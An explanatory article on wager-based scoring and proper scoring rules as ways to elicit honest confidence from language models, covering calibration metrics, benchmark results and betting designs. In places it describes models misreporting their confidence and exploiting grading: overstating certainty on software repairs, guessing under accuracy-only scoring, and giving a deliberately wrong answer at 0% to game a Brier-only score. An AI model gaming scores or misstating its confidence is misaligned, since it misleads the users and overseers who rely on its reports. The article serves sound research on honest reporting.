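# Wager-based scoring as a way to elicit honest confidence from AI systems

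## What a model's confidence is and how it is measured

Wager-based scoring is a family of methods for finding out how sure an AI system is of its own answers. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, will give a percentage when a user asks how confident it is, but a badly wrong percentage has no consequences for the model. Wager-based methods add a stake, such as points, play money or reward during training. The outcome depends on both the stated confidence and whether the answer was right, so overstating its confidence counts against the model. The idea predates chatbots. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published a score for probability forecasts in 1950, and the American SAT exam used to deduct points for wrong answers. Judging whether a stake improves on simply asking requires knowing what a model's confidence is and how good its reports are without a stake.

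The same answer from a model can yield more than one probability. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) illustrates this with the question "What is 952 − 55?", which GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly answers with 897. The obvious way to get a probability is to ask the model how confident it is. Its verbal confidence is what it then writes after its answer, such as "61%" or "medium".

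A researcher with access to the model's internal numbers can measure its confidence without asking the model to state it. Language models write in small pieces of text called tokens, and at each step they compute a probability for every possible next token, so the answer "897" already has a probability. Lin and colleagues point out that this is the probability of a particular wording. A claim that can be phrased in many ways may get a low probability for each phrasing even if the model is confident in the claim. P(True) avoids this problem. The researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads off the probability of the token "True".

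Many commercial developers hide token probabilities, but an outsider can still ask a model the same question ten times and count how often it gives the same answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked three times for Kalai's birthday, gave three different wrong dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Such disagreement is a good warning sign, but agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right because a model can repeat a mistake. In ten attempts, the same model counted either two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one.

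Finally, a model can decline to answer. The option to abstain gives a bound on the model's confidence rather than an exact number. If a model answers only when its confidence is above some threshold, then any answer it gives implies confidence above that threshold. The birthday prompt allowed abstention ("If you know, just respond with DD-MM"), but DeepSeek-V3 never abstained.

### Calibration and discrimination

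Let p be the model's own probability that its answer is correct, q the probability it reports, and y the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers can't observe p directly, but they can compare q with y over many answers. The table shows ten hypothetical answers, six of them correct, under three styles of reporting.

| Reports q | Answers 1–4 (right) | Answer 5 (wrong) | Answers 6–7 (right) | Answers 8–10 (wrong) | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
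|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Inflated | 95% | 95% | 85% | 85% | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Constant | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The graded reports are calibrated because four of the five answers at 80% confidence are right, as are two of the five at 40%. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures miscalibration. It groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of right answers, with larger groups counting for more. The inflated reports have gaps of 15 and 45 points in two groups of equal size, so their ECE is 0.30.

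Another desirable property of confidence is discrimination, which is how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 right-wrong pairs. In the graded row, the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. The inflated reports rank the answers in the same order, so their AUROC is the same.

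The model in the constant row reports its average accuracy, 60%, on every question. Its calibration is therefore perfect, but the user can't tell from its reports which four answers to discard. Its AUROC is 0.5, the value for pure chance, and converting 60% to another number can't raise it. The inflated reports are more useful because anyone with a record of past answers can convert 95% to 80% and 85% to 40%.

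This happens in real experiments as well as in invented tables. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction, then tested it on multiplication and division, where its calibration error was 19.0 points. A baseline that gave the same confidence for every question, using a number chosen from the training questions, had an error of only 8.5 points.

A low ECE is therefore not enough to show that a model's confidence is informative. ECE also depends on how researchers group the answers, and because they do this differently, values from different papers are only roughly comparable. The Brier score, the average of (q − y)², reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and it ranks the three rows sensibly. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability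 it believes.

### How asking became the standard method

In 2022, token probabilities looked like the better source. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found that the largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the options were lettered and all shown to the model. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration clearly worse. They also coined the name P(True) and found that this measure worked better when the model was first shown several of its own attempts at the question.

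At that point, models had to be trained to state their confidence in words. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic problems with its own answers, each labelled with the model's actual success rate on that type of problem. The percentages it then gave stayed moderately calibrated on unfamiliar types of problem. They described this as the first demonstration of a model expressing calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in ordinary language.

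A year later, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) made the case for asking chat models how confident they are. Developers tune these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer. The paper showed that this tuning generally damages the calibration of token probabilities in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Verbal confidence was better calibrated. On trivia questions, GPT-4's ECE was 0.024 when the model stated a number and 0.078 when the researchers counted agreement among ten samples. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, stating a number again gave the lower ECE, but calibration was still poor (0.350, against 0.445 for agreement).

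Another advantage of asking a model for its confidence is that this works on any model that can write. By early 2025, prominent tests included the question. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very difficult academic questions, requires a confidence from 0% to 100% with every answer. The models of that time often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

### What recent models report

Language models are still overconfident on average, though how much depends heavily on the task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, found a mean stated confidence of 88%, while 79% of answers were right. Like people, the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The study isolated this pattern with a task in which a model guesses a person's age at death and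 states the probability that the guess is within a given number of years of the truth, which can be checked against life tables. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, when the true figure was 9.6%. For twenty years, they stated 80.5%, when the true figure was 92.0%. Stated confidence changes with difficulty, but by less than accuracy does, so any headline figure for overconfidence partly reflects how hard the test was.

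The best models now do quite well on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached a Brier score of 0.103, and Claude tended to be underconfident. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, though one volunteer is weak evidence for how models compare with people. Picking at random and reporting 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models.

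Some newer models are still less well calibrated than the best ones. In the question-answering tests of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol put nearly all its answers in the top confidence band, where its stated confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the ordinary test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

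A model can't have memorised the answers to questions about the future. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduces KalshiBench, a test made of 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. All the questions resolved after the training data of the five tested models ended. GPT-5.2 had a mean confidence of 80.1% and was right on 65.3% of the questions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a mean confidence of 73.8% and was right on 69.3%. When confidence exceeded 90%, GPT-5.2 was wrong 27.7% of the time and Claude 20.8%.

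Nel's more dramatic results are less trustworthy. The prompt asked for the probability that the outcome is "yes", and Nel computed ECE on that assumption. But GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 of the 300 questions and gave a number below 50% only once. It was almost certainly reporting confidence in whichever answer it gave, so a confident "no" was counted as a confident "yes". This undermines its reported ECE of 0.395, and with it the conclusion that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. The counts for DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2 show the same mismatch to a lesser degree. Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have reported the probability of "yes", as Nel intended. Its Brier score of 0.227 is only slightly better than the 0.24 a forecaster would get by answering 40%, the overall frequency of "yes", to every question.

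The gap between confidence and accuracy is widest when models judge whether they can complete, or have completed, a long task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models attempt 100 demanding software repairs, then had a fresh instance of the same model inspect each repair and estimate the probability that it worked. GPT-5.2 Codex's average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of its repairs worked. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. The estimates distinguished working repairs from failed ones hardly better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs first cut GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.30, but it lowered its estimates for good and bad repairs by nearly the same amount, so the estimates became no more informative. Forecasts made before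 work starts are also too high. On one set of command-line tasks in *Blind Spots* (2026), they exceeded the true success rate by 13 points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

In mathematics, one model showed the opposite pattern, with fairly good discrimination but poor calibration. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and then to try to settle them. On the 87 that survived an audit, its mean forecast was 61.7%. It solved nine (10.3%), which is remarkable but far below its forecast, and the ECE was 0.513. Yet the AUROC was 0.714, and its success rate on the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher was about three times its rate on the rest. A mathematician could therefore use the forecasts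 to choose which problems to try first, but not to estimate how many the model would solve. These results rest on only nine successes. The 51-point gap is also probably not typical of the model's forecasts in general, because a list limited to problems it rated highly will tend to collect the ones it overrated.

### Why accuracy scores leave no room for doubt

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so answering is better than saying "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. This is true even when guessing a stranger's birthday, with a chance of about 1 in 365 of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks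 they examined grade this way.

Developers choose between models, and between training methods, partly on accuracy scores. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower. Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple remedy on four leading models, sampling two answers to each question and abstaining if they conflicted. This reduced both errors and accuracy for every model, so a developer judging models by accuracy would have had a reason to leave the remedy out.

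A correctness-only reward in training, with one point for a right answer and zero otherwise, creates the same incentive more directly. The reward also does not depend on the stated percentage, so a right answer earns the same with 55% attached as with 99%. This explains guessing better than it explains inflated percentages, because the model has no reason to raise or lower the percentage. The inflation must therefore have another cause. Michael and colleagues and Nel both suggest RLHF, reasoning that people prefer answers that sound assured. That is plausible, but neither study tested it.

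Models seem to have better information about whether their answers are right than their stated confidence conveys. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, while the spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), a simple linear readout of a model's internal activity gives a well-calibrated estimate of whether its answer is correct, but the model's stated confidence varies almost independently of that estimate. A payoff announced in the prompt cannot give a model a usable signal about which of its answers are wrong, but if the model already has one and reports something else, a penalty for false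 certainty might bring the report into line with it. The question is whether a stake makes the report more truthful than simply asking does.

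## Proper scoring rules: why the truthful number scores best

A stake can make reports more truthful only if the truthful report scores best. Many scoring rules that look sensible don't meet this condition, and some reward the exaggeration they seem to discourage.

A scoring rule assigns points to each combination of a reported probability q and an outcome. Suppose a reporter believes that its answer is right with probability p. Its expected score for reporting q is p times the points that q earns when the answer is right, plus 1 − p times the points that q earns when the answer is wrong. The rule is proper if, for every p, no report has a better expected score than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse one.

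Propriety alone is a weak requirement. As Border observes in *Convexity and incentive design*, a rule that gives the same score whatever happens is proper, because lying gains nothing under it, though neither does honesty. The zero-one score, which gives a point if the outcome the reporter called more likely happens, is also proper, but a reporter who believes 70% can say 51% or 99% and expect the same number of points. Only a strictly proper rule gives the reporter a reason to state the exact number.

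### A rule that rewards exaggeration

An obvious way to reward accurate confidence is to give q points for a right answer and 1 − q for a wrong one, where q is the reported confidence. A report of 70% then scores 0.7 if the answer is right and 0.3 if it is wrong, while a report of 100% scores 1 or 0. This seems fair, since a high-confidence report scores high only when the answer is right.

A reporter that is 70% confident scores an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points if it reports 70%. If it reports 100%, it averages 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70 points, so it gains 0.12 points per question by overstating its confidence.

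The expected score is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which rearranges to (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q, a straight line in q. If p is above 50%, the line slopes upwards, so the best report is 100%. If p is below 50%, the best report is 0%. *ExpEcon Methods*, Healy's lecture slides on how economists elicit beliefs, uses this linear score as the standard example of a rule that isn't proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) warns against a version of it for continuous quantities "despite its intuitive appeal". A model that maximised the expected linear score would report only 0% or 100%, so a user would learn only whether p was above or below 50%.

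### The Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores

The linear score is equivalent to a penalty equal to the distance between q and y. The Brier score squares that distance, and this is enough to make honesty the best policy. A right answer costs (1 − q)² and a wrong one costs q², so the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on the report. The term (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the honest report has a lower expected loss than any other. A reporter who believes 70% expects to lose 0.21 by saying 70%, 0.22 by saying 80% and 0.30 by saying 100%.

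Squaring works because each further step towards certainty lowers the penalty by less than the last if the answer is right, and raises it by more if the answer is wrong. The expected decrease and increase balance at q = p. Under the linear score, every step changes the penalty by the same amount, so the two never balance and the reporter reports complete certainty.

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) addressed a practical problem at the US Weather Bureau. Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts, and forecasters often found it easier to analyse the grading system than the weather. Brier called this "hedging" or "playing the system", and proposed a score that would give forecasters no reason to do it. He wrote that those who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would fool nobody but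 themselves. His original formula adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so its values are twice those given here. Border finds Brier's argument hard to follow and credits the statistician I. J. Good with the first proof that a particular rule is strictly proper.

Good's logarithmic score, from a 1952 paper, is ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the reported confidence. Both are negative or zero, and higher is better. If the system's actual confidence is p, its expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and the slope in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q). Setting the slope to zero gives p(1 − q) = q(1 − p), which holds only when q = p. The slope is positive below that point and negative above it, so the honest report maximizes the expected score.

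A third rule, the spherical score, gives q/√(q² + (1 − q)²) for a right answer and (1 − q)/√(q² + (1 − q)²) for a wrong one. Healy traces it to Roby's 1964 work. We can draw the belief as an arrow with coordinates (p, 1 − p) and the report as an arrow of length 1 in the direction (q, 1 − q). The expected score is the length of the belief arrow times the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, so it is largest when they point the same way, which happens when q = p.

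The table gives the expected result of each report for someone who believes 70%.

| Report | Linear (higher is better) | Brier (lower is better) | Logarithmic (higher is better) | Spherical (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.707 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.762 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.22 | −0.64 | 0.752 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.729 |
| 99% | 0.70 | 0.29 | −1.39 | 0.703 |
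| 100% | 0.70 | 0.30 | −∞ | 0.700 |

### Every proper rule comes from a convex curve

These three rules belong to an infinite family, and a graph shows what they have in common. For a fixed report, say 80%, the expected score plotted against the reporter's belief p is a straight line, because it is an average of two fixed scores with weights p and 1 − p. Each possible report has its own line. The rule is proper if, at every belief, the line for the honest report is the highest or ties for highest. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always a convex curve, one that bends upwards like a bowl, and under a proper rule each honest line touches it at its own belief. The linear score fails because the lines for 0% and 100% make up the whole upper edge, so at a belief of 70% the line for 100% is higher than the line for 70%.

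Conversely, any smooth convex curve G(p) gives a proper scoring rule, which is strictly proper if the curve has no straight stretches. The tangent to the curve at q determines both scores. Its height at p = 1, G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q), is the score for a right answer, and its height at p = 0, G(q) − qG′(q), is the score for a wrong one, where G′ is the slope of G. With G(p) = p² − p, the scores are −(1 − q)² and −q², which is the Brier score with its sign reversed.

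The computer scientist John McCarthy stated a general theorem of this kind in 1956, without a proof. McCarthy (1981), in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, recalled the problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he reveals his actual subjective probabilities. McCarthy also wanted the weatherman to carry out the measurements that his customer would have paid for. The convex curve helps with this too, because better information raises an honest reporter's expected score. Under the Brier score, a reporter at 70% who can check the answer and become certain cuts its expected loss from 0.21 to zero. McCarthy admitted in the letter that he had lost interest before understanding an error that the mathematician Gleason had found in the case of only two possible weathers.

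Hendrickson and Buehler published a full proof in 1971. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), Leonard Savage used scoring rules in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, in which a probability is a person's degree of belief. The modern reference is Gneiting and Raftery (2007), which makes Savage's result rigorous and covers forecasts of almost any kind of quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature. The two-outcome case is enough for a model's confidence in one answer.

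### What a lie costs

The proof shows that a lie worsens the expected score, but the amount can be tiny. Under the Brier score, reporting q when you believe p adds (q − p)² to the expected penalty, so overstating 70% by one point adds 0.0001 and overstating it by ten points adds 0.01. Luck easily hides differences of this size. Suppose two reporters give the same answers and know that each answer is 70% likely to be right, but one always reports 80%. On the seven in ten questions they get right, the exaggerator scores better by 0.05 each time, and on the others it scores worse by 0.15. They would need to answer about 340 questions before the expected gap between their average scores was twice its standard error.

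Raising the stakes doesn't make the difference easier to see, because multiplying every payment by 100 also multiplies the random variation by 100. Choosing another rule helps only at some probabilities. Healy shows that if all payments must lie between 0 and 1, no rule has a stronger minimum incentive for honesty than the Brier score, paid as 1 − (q − y)². The incentive against a small lie depends on how sharply the convex curve bends. Bounded payments limit the total bending, and the Brier score spreads it evenly. If another rule's curve bends more near certainty, it must bend less somewhere else.

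The logarithmic score does not have this limit because its penalties are unbounded, and it penalizes misreports most heavily near 0% and 100%. Under the Brier score, a wrong answer scores 0.90 at 95% confidence and 1 at 100%, so someone who believes 95% but claims certainty expects to lose only 0.0025. Under the logarithmic score, the expected loss from the same lie is infinite. For a model that believed 82% but said 98%, a gap like GPT-5.6 Sol's in question answering, the lie would worsen the expected Brier score from 0.148 to 0.173 and the expected logarithmic score from −0.47 to −0.72.

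This makes the logarithmic score attractive where false certainty is the main worry, but it is awkward to use. A single wrong answer at 100% brings the average for a whole test to minus infinity, so a grader has to cap the reports. Rounding also causes problems. If a reporter may choose only between 90% and 100%, 90% gives the better expected logarithmic score even for someone who is 99.9% sure. Healy notes that the Brier score and its rescaled versions are the only proper rules under which the permitted number nearest to the reporter's true confidence is always the best choice.

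The Brier score also penalizes overstatement and understatement equally. Saying 90% when you believe 70% worsens your expected score by 0.04, and so does saying 70% when you believe 90%. Under the logarithmic score, the overstatement worsens it by 0.154 and the understatement by 0.116. Savage showed that, apart from rescaling, squared distance is the only symmetric penalty that a proper rule can have for a two-outcome event. Which rule is better therefore depends on how much a user would lose from each kind of error.

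### Calibration and discrimination in one score

So far the argument has been about one belief and one report. The same algebra explains why the Brier score is a better summary of many reports than ECE is. Put answers with the same reported confidence q into one group, and let a be the share of that group that is right. The group's average Brier score is a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q². This is the expression from the proof with a in place of p, so it equals (q − a)² + a(1 − a). Averaging over all the groups, with larger groups counting for more, and writing A for the overall accuracy, gives

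Brier score = average of (q − a)² − average of (a − A)² + A(1 − A).

The average of (q − a)² measures miscalibration, the same gap that ECE measures without squaring. The average of (a − A)² measures separation, which is large when some groups are mostly right and others mostly wrong. This term is subtracted, so more separation improves the score. The remaining term, A(1 − A), is the same for a given set of answers however confidence is reported. The ten hypothetical answers from the discussion of calibration, six of them right, split up as follows.

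| Reports | Miscalibration | Separation | A(1 − A) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded (80% or 40%) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Inflated (95% or 85%) | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Constant (60%) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The graded and constant reports both have an ECE of zero, but the Brier score of the constant reports is 0.04 worse because they don't separate answers that are more likely to be correct from those that are less likely.

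Brier made this point in 1950 with ten real forecasts of rain. Their score, halved to match the formula used here, was 0.095. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would have scored a worse 0.21. He wrote that good agreement between forecast and observed probabilities doesn't show how useful forecasts are, because the most useful ones tend to be those near 0% or 100%. Gneiting and Raftery call this closeness to certainty "sharpness", and describe the goal of forecasting as maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

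A single Brier score doesn't show whether a poor result comes from weak separation or from miscalibration. Reports with a separation of 0.04 and a miscalibration of 0.04 would score 0.24, the same as the constant reports, but relabelling would improve only the former. This is a good reason to publish a measure of discrimination such as AUROC next to the Brier score.

Scores from different tests are also hard to compare, because the term A(1 − A) varies with accuracy. Border illustrates this with the television weatherman in the film *L.A. Story*, who forecasts successfully days ahead because the weather in Los Angeles is always perfect. Meteorologists correct for this with a skill score, which expresses the improvement over a simple reference forecast as a share of the greatest possible improvement. Claude Opus 4.5's narrow lead over a constant forecast on KalshiBench amounts to a skill score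 of about 0.05 out of 1. But Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally not proper, even when they are calculated from a proper score. The potential gain from misreporting shrinks as the number of forecasts grows, so this matters most on small tests.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem guarantees that honest reporting is the best strategy only under certain conditions, and meteorologists could more safely assume most of those conditions than people scoring a language model can.

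The reporter must have a probability to report. A weatherman who says 70% presumably has some degree of belief that the number could match or misrepresent. Different ways of measuring a language model's confidence in an answer can give different probabilities, and the theorem doesn't specify which one is p. A scoring rule also can't supply knowledge that the reporter lacks.

It also assumes that the grader is always right. If a grader marks one correct answer in ten as wrong and makes no other mistakes, a model that gives its answer a 70% chance of being correct and takes these errors into account should report 63%. In general, the best report is the probability that the grader will mark the answer correct, which is the probability that the answer is correct only if the grader never errs.

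The reporter must also be unable to influence the outcome. This holds for weather forecasters, who can't make it rain, but not for a model that chooses the answer it is scored on. If only the Brier score counts, a deliberately wrong answer reported at 0% confidence scores as well as a right answer at 100%.

Finally, the reporter must want to maximize the expected score. Suppose the payment is 1 − (q − y)² dollars and the belief is 70%. A reporter whose utility is the square root of the payment maximizes expected utility by reporting about 65%, while one whose utility is the square of the payment does so by reporting 100%. A contestant who gains only by finishing first may also prefer extreme reports, because they raise the chance of a very high total.

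People may also give unlikely outcomes too much weight. Under the Brier score, someone who believes 95% and says 75% gives up 0.06 if the answer is right and gains 0.34 if it is wrong. This trade lowers their expected score, because they expect to be right 19 times out of 20, but it will tempt anyone who overweights the unlikely gain. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* shows that people who distort probabilities in this way when making choices report their distorted weights instead of their beliefs. A researcher who knows the form of the distortion can recover the true belief.

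A language model may not try to maximise its score at all. A scoring rule in a prompt gives the model no money and, outside training, no reward. The theorem identifies the report that a score-maximiser would give, but only experiments can show whether a model behaves like one.

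## How a bet reveals a probability, and when it does not

A scoring rule grades a stated probability. A bet seems to make stating one unnecessary, because the terms on which someone will bet already imply a probability. Suppose a ticket is worth 100 points if an answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. To someone who thinks the answer has probability p of being right, the ticket is worth 100p points on average. Someone who would buy it for 69 points but not for 71 therefore seems to think the answer is about 70% likely to be right.

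The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti built theories of probability on this idea. In *Truth and probability*, Ramsey (1931) argued that the odds a person finds acceptable measure the strength of a belief. De Finetti used the price of a ticket like the one above. If a bettor's prices break the laws of probability, some combination of bets at those prices will lose whatever happens. For example, someone who pays 70 points for a ticket on "right" and 50 for a ticket on "wrong" has spent 120 points on a pair that always returns 100.

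It is hard to get people to reveal their true price, because a buyer has a reason to name a low one and a seller a high one. One remedy is to have one person name a price and let the other decide who buys and who sells at that price. This works as long as the first person can't guess which side the other will take.

### The all-or-nothing stake

It is simpler to fix the odds and let the bettor choose how much to stake, in the hope that surer bettors will stake more. Suppose the bettor has 100 points and may stake any number s of them at even odds, so that a right answer wins s points and a wrong one loses s points. The expected gain is

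ps − (1 − p)s = s(2p − 1).

If p is above 50%, every extra point staked adds the same amount to the expected gain, so a bettor who maximises expected winnings stakes all 100 points. The expected gain is 2 points at p = 51% and 98 points at p = 99%, but the stake is the same. If p is below 50%, the best stake is zero.

The linear score has the same fault, because its expected value also rises by 2p − 1 for each unit of reported confidence.

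Changing the odds only moves the cut-off above which a bettor stakes everything. Suppose each staked point wins b points, and the bettor stakes s points on an answer they believe is right with probability p. The expected gain is s[pb − (1 − p)], so the bettor stakes everything when p is above 1/(1 + b). When a bettor has to risk nine points to win one, the cut-off is 90%. Staking everything then shows that p is above 90%, and staking nothing shows that it is below, but neither shows by how much.

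### The Kelly stake

Few people would bet everything they own on a 51% chance. In 1956, John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much a gambler should stake when the winnings from each bet can be staked on the next. Suppose a gambler stakes everything ten times in a row, each time with a 70% chance of doubling the money. Average final wealth is 29 times the starting amount, but all of that average comes from the 2.8% chance of winning every bet and finishing with 1,024 times the starting amount, because a gambler who loses even once finishes with nothing.

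Because each bet multiplies wealth, the logarithm of wealth adds up from one bet to the next. Over enough bets, a gambler who maximises expected log wealth each time is almost certain to finish ahead of one who always stakes some other fraction. Let f be the fraction of wealth staked at even odds. Wealth is multiplied by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss, so the gambler maximises

p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

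The slope in f is p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f). Setting it to zero gives p(1 − f) = (1 − p)(1 + f), and so

f = 2p − 1.

The slope falls as f rises, so this is a maximum. At p = 70% the gambler stakes 40%, and after seven wins and three losses has about 2.3 times the starting wealth. At p = 51% the stake is 2%, and at p = 99% it is 98%. (Below 50% the formula is negative, which means betting against the answer if the rules allow it.)

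At even odds, a gambler who follows the Kelly rule stakes a fraction f = 2p − 1 of their wealth, where p is their probability of being right. An observer who knows that the gambler follows this rule can recover that probability from the stake, since p = (1 + f)/2. Staking a fraction 2q − 1 multiplies wealth by 2q if the answer is right and by 2(1 − q) if it is wrong, so log wealth changes by ln q or ln(1 − q), plus ln 2. Apart from that constant, this is the logarithmic score for reporting q, so the gambler maximizes expected log wealth by choosing q = p.

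But the observer has to know the rule. The table shows the best stake at even odds for four bettors with the same beliefs but different attitudes to risk. Bettors in lower rows mind losses more.

| The bettor maximises the expected value of | p = 51% | p = 70% | p = 90% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wealth | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| the square root of wealth | 4% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9% |
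| the logarithm of wealth | 2% | 40% | 80% | 98% |
| −1/wealth | 1% | 21% | 50% | 82% |

A 40% stake means a belief of about 60% for the second bettor, 70% for the third and 84% for the fourth. So the size of a stake reveals p only to someone who already knows the bettor's attitude to risk.

Stakes can still show which answers a bettor trusts more. Each of the last three bettors stakes more as p rises above 50%, so each bettor's stakes rank those answers correctly even though the amounts are hard to interpret. This works only if the bettor's attitude to risk stays the same from question to question, which is a reasonable assumption for a cautious investor but a much less reasonable one for a language model given play money.

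### Betting at random odds

In a better design, the agent gives an answer and reports a probability q that it is right. The experimenter then draws a threshold t uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If q is at least t, the agent bets on its answer and wins a prize if the answer is right. If q is below t, the agent instead gets a lottery ticket that wins the same prize with probability t.

Suppose an agent believes its answer has a 70% chance of being right. It should bet on its answer when t, the lottery's chance of winning, is below 70%, and take the lottery when t is above 70%. Reporting 70% produces exactly these choices. Reporting 80% changes the choice only when t falls between 70% and 80%, which happens a tenth of the time. The agent then bets on an answer with a 70% chance of being right instead of taking a lottery with a 75% chance of winning on average. Exaggerating therefore lowers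 its overall chance of winning by 0.5 percentage points, and doesn't help at any value of t.

To get the general formula, add up the thresholds. Those below q each give a chance p of winning, which contributes pq. Those above q each give a chance t, and averaging t over the range from q to 1 contributes (1 − q²)/2. With a prize of 1, the expected payoff is

pq + (1 − q²)/2.

If a system believes a claim has probability p and reports q, the slope of its expected payoff in q is p − q. This slope is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so the expected payoff is highest at q = p. Misreporting lowers the expected payoff by (q − p)²/2, half as much as under the Brier score.

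The reported number determines which bet the agent takes, but it can't improve the terms of either bet. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak used the same principle in 1964 to find out how much people would pay for something. The buyer names a bid, a random draw sets the price, and the buyer pays that price if it is below the bid. Bidding low doesn't make the item cheaper, and the buyer may miss a price they would have accepted. According to *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009), the economists David Grether and Charles Holt each suggested the version for probabilities, and Edi Karni developed it in 2009.

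The random-threshold bet also removes the effect of risk attitude. There is only one prize, so a report can change the chance of winning but not the amount. Cautious and reckless agents both want the highest chance of winning, so neither gains by misreporting.

For a known outcome y, the payoff averaged over the thresholds is

yq + (1 − q²)/2 = ½ + ½[y − (y − q)²].

Inside the brackets, y is a reward for being correct and (y − q)² is the Brier penalty. The penalty alone would score a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence the same as a right answer at 100%, but the reward makes the right answer score higher. The wrong answer leaves the agent with the lottery every time and wins half the time on average, while the right one always wins. An agent that reports its confidence honestly has an expected score of (1 + p²)/2, which rises with p, so it should also give the answer it thinks most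 likely. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive a training reward from the same average over thresholds.

A bet can still fail to reveal the probability if the agent has another stake in the outcome. Someone who will lose their savings if an answer is wrong needs the prize more in that case, and can insure against the loss by reporting a lower q. Hossain and Okui cite a 1995 proof by Karni and Zvi Safra that no scoring rule can recover the probability in this situation unless the experimenter knows the person's utility function completely.

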